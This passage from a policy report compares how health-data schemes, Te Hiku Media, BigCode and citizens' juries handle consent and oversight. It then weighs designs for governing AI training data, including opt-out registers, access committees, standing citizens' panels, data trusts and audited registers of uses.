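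Users of a large website lack almost everything in the table, but a smaller group might not. Members of an epilepsy forum share a condition, and may trust the volunteers who run it more than any company. They could close the forum to outsiders and collect new accounts of seizures for a model of their own. Building one is also getting easier. At the University of Waikato, Keegan and Eng built a synthetic Māori voice from less than eight hours of good recordings, though reading text aloud is a narrower task than understanding every speaker. But the forum's old posts would still be in other people's datasets. Te Hiku could keep control of its archive largely because it started before anyone else wanted the data. Mahelona acknowledges in slides that big technology companies "didn't (yet) care".

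## The cases compared, and designs for oversight of training data

Of all the cases, Te Hiku Media comes closest to meeting the five tests set out in the background.

| Case | Do people know? | Can they refuse? | Do they help set terms? | Must anyone answer or obey? | Can use be checked and stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| care.data | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| National data opt-out | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
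| Juries on health records | Jurors only | No | Partly | No | No |
| Ireland's jury on AI | Jurors only | No | Partly | No | No |
| Foresight | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| European Health Data Space, from 2029 | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Objections to AI developers | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Public input into alignment | Participants only | No | Partly | No | No |
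| Te Hiku Media | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Some of these scores are borderline. New South Wales promised its jury a public response, which most juries never get. Foresight scores "partly" on terms because a few lay members voted on the project, although hardly any patients knew about it.

The arrangements that let people refuse the use of their data mostly gave them no say over the terms. The juries and company consultations gave people a say over the terms but no way to refuse. Foresight gave some people a limited way to refuse and others a limited say over the terms.

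Projects stopped when somebody could withhold data. Family doctors controlled records that the NHS would need again after Foresight. Patients had the same kind of leverage in 2021. *Unlocking the promise of UK health data* (Redhead, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) attributes the halt of the GP data plan to the combined value of the records that more than a million people had withdrawn, or thought they had. Jurors and people who rated chatbot answers had nothing to withhold, which may explain why so few of them were owed a reply.

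Nine cases are too few to prove this, and they are not a fair sample. Projects that upset people attract inquiries and researchers, while a well-run registry that nobody complains about does not.

### How far health data resembles training data

NHS England knows whose records it has. Each patient has an NHS number, so software can match a refusal to a record. Anyone who wants a record must go through a hospital or GP practice. The stated purpose is better care, so a jury can judge a request by whether it serves that purpose.

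Scraped text has none of these advantages. A forum post may carry only a nickname, and its author could live anywhere. A chatbot that learns from it will also write school essays and fix software, so it is hard to say which public benefit to weigh. Copies make matters worse. Suppose a filter finds any given copy of a post nine times out of ten. If the post exists in one place, the developer has a 90% chance of removing it. If ten websites have copied it, and the filter's misses are unrelated, the chance of removing every copy is:

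0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

The economist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that local users had managed for generations. Garrido-Merchán (2026) applies her findings to AI in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tend to have clear boundaries around both the resource and the group entitled to use it. A national health service has something like both boundaries, but the web has neither. *Terms of Care* (2026) makes a related point about AI in general, that methods for involving a community assume a local setting while AI systems operate worldwide.

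Unlike catching a fish, copying a web page doesn't use it up. But scraping can still reduce what people share, because they may respond by closing their sites. Tarkowski (2025), in *Data Governance in Open Source AI*, warns of a "data winter", in which fewer people see data as something to share for the common good.

The contrast is easy to overstate, though. HSCIC left objections unapplied for two years, despite having a known population and a public purpose. And although billions of people wrote the web, only a small number of companies train the largest models on it, so a regulator has few companies to oversee. Those companies also need enormous amounts of computing power, which Garrido-Merchán describes as easy to detect, measure and deny. A government could therefore require cloud providers to obtain a list of data sources from a customer before renting them a very large cluster. It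 would need a separate rule for developers that own their data centres.

A health service can control a model trained on hospital records while the model stays inside the secure data environment. If the finished model leaves, the health service can't recall every copy, which is much the same problem faced by someone whose post was scraped.

The people who rate answers for alignment data are known and fairly few, and developers commission more ratings as they go, so developers can agree terms with raters before the rating begins. But the chatbot's users are all over the world, and users who dislike how it behaves have no data of their own in the training set to withdraw.

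### An opt-out register for training runs

Under this design, people would record a refusal once, in a register that every developer must check. Before each training run, the developer would take the latest list, remove the matching data, and publish the cut-off date and the number of removals. With one run a year, a person who objects at a random time would wait six months on average for the objection to take effect. Parliament or the EU would probably have to create the register, because a developer that removes data voluntarily gives an advantage to rivals that don't.

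Programmers already have something similar. BigCode, a research project led by the AI platform Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, built a collection of public code called The Stack. BigCode's *The Stack* explains that programmers can check whether the collection contains their code and ask for its removal. When BigCode trained its StarCoder model, it excluded code whose owners had objected by 9 February 2023, according to Stanford CRFM's *BigCode/HuggingFace/ServiceNow*. The *BigCode Governance Card* (2023) also describes work on crediting programmers when a model produces near-copies of their code.

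Removals were hard to enforce in copies that other people had already downloaded. Anyone who downloads The Stack must agree to keep it up to date, but The Turing Way, an online research handbook, reports 50,200 downloads by May 2023, and it is hard to see how anyone could check them all. BigCode's own releases were also a problem. In *Legal issue(s)*, a complaint posted on Hugging Face, one user, arborelia, says the project removed the programmer's code from one version of the dataset but kept distributing the previous version and trained StarCoder2 on it. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that the latest edition, which runs to August 2025, also removes code only in later releases, so early downloaders receive the code of people who object afterwards.

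A register is easier to keep for code than for scraped text, because the address of a GitHub project includes its owner's username. A register for scraped text would need people's names, nicknames and links to what they had written. It would cost far more to run and would be dangerous if it leaked.

### An access committee

A committee works only where somebody holds the data and can refuse access to it. In this design, the committee would include lay members and publish its decision before training starts. A data holder can set one up itself, as British researchers did with their six-member public panel, but a committee created by law would be more independent of the organisation whose projects it reviews.

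*Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI* (Tarkowski and Warso, 2024) describes Finland's national permit system, in which researchers apply to Findata and then work in its secure environment, Kapseli. A country could add lay members to a permit authority like Findata without changing how permits work.

The main drawback is delay. Under the European Health Data Space, the ordinary time limits for deciding on an application, collecting the records and making them available add up to eight months. The usual failure is to approve too much at once, as happened with Foresight. Requiring a separate application for every new model would prevent this, but would mean more paperwork for routine studies.

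Some AI datasets have similar access controls. The Allen Institute for AI requires people to request access to Dolma, its large collection of training text. This lets the institute see who is using its version, but a company it turned away could collect many of the same pages from the web.

### A standing citizens' panel

A citizens' jury is easy to ignore because it disbands after a few days, whereas a standing panel would still be meeting when the developer's reply was due. Its members would be drawn by lot and serve for perhaps a year, with a few leaving every few months. They would choose some of their own questions. The developer would have 60 days to say publicly what it will change and to explain any refusals.

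*Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) describes the Boule, a standing council in Athens 2,500 years ago whose 500 citizens were chosen by lot, served for a year and consulted experts on technical matters. A more recent case is discouraging for the duty to respond. In 2019 France brought together 150 citizens to propose climate policies, and the president promised to put their proposals forward "without a filter". They produced 149 proposals, but the government weakened several of the most important ones in its 2021 climate law.

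The French president made the promise and decided what counted as keeping it. A developer would be in the same position unless a law set the deadline for responding and a regulator could penalise a failure to respond. Two Swiss universities held an assembly on AI in November 2025, in which 40 people wrote 20 proposals (EPFL AI Center, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026), but a university can't oblige a developer to respond.

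A large AI company could easily afford a panel, so cost is a poor reason not to try one. At the £100 a day that English organisers paid jurors, 30 members meeting 12 days a year would receive £36,000 in total. Staff, travel and witnesses would cost several times more. A more likely failure is that the company replies politely but changes nothing. A duty to answer gives journalists and regulators a response to quote, but it doesn't force the company to agree.

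### A data trust or commons

In a data trust, people give control of their data, or their rights over it, to trustees who must act in their interest. In a data cooperative, the members own the organisation and vote on its rules, much as in a credit union. Both manage data as a commons, a resource that a community shares and governs by its own rules. Either can license the data for some purposes and refuse others. Te Hiku's guardianship works in a similar way, though it is based on Māori custom.

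After the 2021 opt-outs, Redhead and colleagues explored whether a trust for GP records would regain people's support. They surveyed 184 patients, interviewed 18 people and held two focus groups with 22 participants, but did not set up a trust. Participants generally liked the idea. One wanted a board made up mostly of the people whose data the trust held, while another worried about "a compliant board of trustees". The focus groups were not typical of the public, since the organisers recruited them through a patients' newsletter and at least ten members had ties to health or social care.

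Redhead and colleagues recommend setting up the trust as a charity. A charity must exist for the public benefit, whereas the directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to the company, even if it has social aims. The trust would still need funding and the cooperation of GP practices, which control the records. For funding, they considered subscriptions and access fees. Fees look awkward because the most likely customers are companies, and participants were strongly averse to companies profiting from their data. A trust that relied on fees could come to depend on customers its members distrust.

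In September 2025 the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, launched Mozilla Data Collective, a platform on which communities set terms for AI training data. The foundation reports more than 300 datasets in 286 languages. Some contributors want their data to stay in projects in their own region, while others accept commercial use as long as the buyer isn't a technology giant (Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025)). Buyers pay a 5% charge on top of the price. By June 2026 owners could also approve individual requests, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

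Mozilla's older project, Common Voice, attaches no such conditions. The Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction* explains that more than a million people have contributed to the project's 36,000 hours of speech, which anyone may use for any purpose. These terms suit volunteers who mainly want software to understand their language, but they would not have suited Te Hiku, which wanted to decide who built the software.

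Enforcement is the main weakness of licensing, as Axios points out, since a buyer can break the terms without the seller knowing. With a trust, a member's departure doesn't change a model already trained on their data. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026), which proposes data trusts as part of a wider system, suggests writing safeguards into the rules beforehand, including audits, differential privacy and restrictions on keeping models trained on departed members' data. A trust can insist on such terms only if developers need its data. If they can scrape a good enough substitute, they will probably do that instead.

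### A public register of uses, with audits

None of the other designs works well if nobody knows what a developer has trained on. For each training run, the developer would list its sources, the dates it collected them, the refusals it applied and the models it produced. An independent auditor would then compare this list with the data.

A legislature would have to require this of all large developers. The EU has made a start with its AI Act, which, Tarkowski and Warso note, obliges developers of general-purpose models to provide information about their training data. Voluntary disclosure seems to be declining. They cite an audit of 1,800 datasets that found declining efforts to document them. Size is a weak excuse for poor documentation, since the research group EleutherAI published detailed documentation for the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection.

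Auditors wouldn't have to read everything. Suppose one document in every 1,000 should have been removed. The chance that a random sample of 3,000 documents contains at least one of them is:

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%

The calculation is the same for a million documents or a trillion. But the auditor has to recognise a document that shouldn't be there, which is easy if it comes from a website the developer promised to avoid and hard if it is a post written under a nickname.

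OpenSAFELY's public log and PwC's review of past data releases are precedents from health services for the two halves of this design. Such an audit fails mainly when it checks only paperwork, as PwC's did. An auditor of AI companies would need access to the datasets themselves, and developers would object that this exposes trade secrets. Having auditors work in a secure room on the developer's premises could address much of that objection.

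### One model, three kinds of data

Suppose a company wants to build an assistant for people with epilepsy. It plans to train the assistant on neurology records from NHS hospitals and ten years of posts from epilepsy forums, then refine it with 50,000 ratings of its draft answers.

| Design | Patient records | Scraped forum posts | Preference ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out register | Good fit, as NHS numbers identify the records | Poor fit, because of nicknames and copies | Little use, as raters can decline the job |
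| Access committee | Good fit, as hospitals can withhold records | Poor fit, unless the forum closes its pages | Little use, as the company owns the ratings |
| Standing panel | Useful for purposes and profits | Useful for deciding which sites to leave out | Good fit, as members can read the instructions |
| Trust or commons | Possible, if hospitals and practices cooperate | Possible for new posts, too late for old ones | Possible, if patient groups collect their own |
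| Register and audit | Good fit | Good fit, and perhaps the only check | Useful for showing who the raters were |

To use the records, the company would apply to a committee, which could ask whether it needs every patient's full history. Before training began, the hospitals would remove the records of people who had opted out. The company would train the model in a secure environment, and an auditor would test the model for memorised details before allowing it to leave that environment.

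The forum posts are harder to keep out of training data. A patient who used the register might keep her neurologist's notes out of the model while the company trained on her own account of the same seizures. The most workable rule would cover whole sites. A panel could recommend that developers leave out each health forum unless the volunteers who run it agree, and an auditor could check for those sites by name. The volunteers would then be in a position to bargain, as Te Hiku was.

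With the ratings, somebody has to decide how many of the raters should have epilepsy. In the earlier invented example, 70% of people without epilepsy preferred an answer that sent the user to a doctor, and 20% of people with epilepsy did. If s is the share of raters who have it, the two answers come out equal when:

0.7 × (1 − s) + 0.2 × s = 0.5

so s = 0.4. Below 40%, training pushes the assistant towards referring people to a doctor, and above 40% towards explaining. No formula can say which is right. A panel that included people with epilepsy, their families and a few neurologists could at least argue it out, and the company would have to explain itself if it chose differently.

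### The "Right to AI"

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, would go further than a duty to explain. They argue for a "Right to AI", meaning that the people an AI system affects should help to govern it. The idea comes from the philosopher Henri Lefebvre, who thought city-dwellers had a right to shape their city. They combine it with Sherry Arnstein's "ladder" of 1969, which ranks public participation from manipulation up to citizen control, and arrive at four tiers:

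1. Consumer-based. People use the product and may fill in a feedback form. The training switch in a chatbot's settings belongs about here.
2. Private organisation-led. A company collects views and decides what to do with them, as Anthropic and OpenAI did.
3. Government-controlled. Officials set binding rules, as in the European Health Data Space.
4. Citizen-controlled. Communities govern the data and the system's aims, with specialists to help them. Te Hiku comes closest, and Māori data sovereignty is one of the nine projects that Mushkani and colleagues examine.

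A community reaches the second tier by setting up regular channels to a company, and the third when the law requires community audits or gives a council some authority. The fourth requires trusts or cooperatives with legally enforceable ownership, and training for the people who run them. In fields such as health care and aviation, Mushkani and colleagues would let communities set the values and leave technical limits to specialists.

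Another of the nine projects, WeBuildAI, provides the best evidence that participation can change a system. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations designed a program for allocating donations. In tests on past data, it allocated more to organisations in areas with high poverty and little access to food than human staff had. But everyone involved belonged to one network with a shared aim, unlike the people whose writing is on the web.

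The tiers are useful for describing the cases, but they are a poor measure of power. care.data was government-controlled, but it gave patients less of a response than OpenAI, one tier below, gave its participants. The tiers also have no obvious place for the GPs who got Foresight paused, since they were neither the government nor the public.

### Delay, capture and dissent

Ter-Minassian sets out the case that deliberation is too slow for AI, because the technology changes faster than public bodies can consult and some decisions can't wait, as with lockdowns in the pandemic. The objection is strongest where an AI model would do some good. If a program for detecting sepsis would prevent ten deaths a month, delaying it eight months for review would mean 80 more deaths.

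That is a reason for a fast route in urgent cases, with an expiry date so that emergency permission doesn't turn into general permission, as the GPs feared with Foresight. It's a weaker argument against oversight in general, because an opt-out register and an audit can run alongside a developer's ordinary work. Lawmaking is slow without citizens' panels too. Brazil's senators held public hearings but no panel when they wrote a unified AI law, which they began drafting in March 2022 and passed in December 2024. Skipping consultation can also cause delays, as it did for care.data, which spent more than two years on hold before NHS England cancelled it. But that risk matters only to developers who might be stopped. A company that can finish training before anyone objects saves time by not asking, so the rules have to cover its competitors as well.

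Capture is harder to rule out. Ter-Minassian reports that activists lobbied members of the French climate convention near the venue, and that some members felt experts were steering them. An AI company could lobby with far more money. Drawing members by lot and replacing them regularly makes it harder for a company to cultivate friends on a panel, and a levy on all developers would keep any one of them from controlling the panel's budget. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* also proposes that members be able to recall their delegates, because voluntary groups can develop informal hierarchies that are harder to challenge than official ones. Even with these safeguards, the panel would get much of its information from the company, so it would need the audits. Outsiders would also need ways to contest decisions the panel had approved.

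If a panel of 25 approves the use of health records by 20 to 5, it has decided for millions of people, some of whom would have voted with the five. For patient records, the solution is to keep the individual opt-out whatever the panel decides, so that the panel sets the terms only for people who don't opt out.

Opting out doesn't help with alignment data, because a user can't withdraw from other people's ratings. Ireland's rule, which required 80% of jurors to find a recommendation at least tolerable, could work against the minorities it seems to protect if a company adopted it. When a proposal falls short of 80%, the developer carries on with whatever it was doing, which the same minority may like even less. The rules therefore need to include a fallback for when a panel can't agree. The developer could leave out disputed training data, and let users choose when a style of answer is disputed.

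### Deliberation across borders

A British panel could represent British patients, but the people who wrote the text scraped for AI training live all over the world. In *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, Davies sets out options for involving people worldwide, based on interviews and workshops in mid-2024. One is a single global assembly.

In early 2026, a Global Civic Assembly of 105 people discussed climate and food in 14 three-hour online sessions, working in groups by time zone, according to Bürgerrat's *Climate and food from a global perspective*. Its 42 hours of discussion exceeded those of most health juries. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, each member represented some 78 million, so a country the size of the UK could expect less than one seat. An assembly of that size can work through an argument, but it is too small to represent every language community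 whose recordings a developer wants.

Another option is to hold many local discussions and combine the results. A coalition that launched at the 2025 AI summit in Paris planned local dialogues and a global deliberative poll, reaching 10,000 people in more than 100 countries (Democracy Without Borders). In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer questions before and after discussing them. An even spread would mean about 100 people per country, with a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points in each. Results by country could show that people in Kenya and Canada want different things from a developer, which a global average would hide.

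Neither option settles who has to respond to the public's conclusions. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026), Davies and three co-authors ask the organisers of international AI meetings to create "docking points", where officials would have to hear and consider the conclusions of public deliberations. The obvious place for one was the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, it drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries. The Global Network Initiative reports that people at a separate event in Geneva that month were still working out what a citizens' track should look like.

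The UN can't order a company to change its training data, but regulators in large markets can, at least for products sold there. If the EU, the UK and a few other governments put the same question to their own panels, and each required developers to answer, a company would have to defend the same policy to the public in each place. People in countries without such a regulator would still depend on other countries' panels to raise their concerns, which is the main argument for having a global assembly as well.
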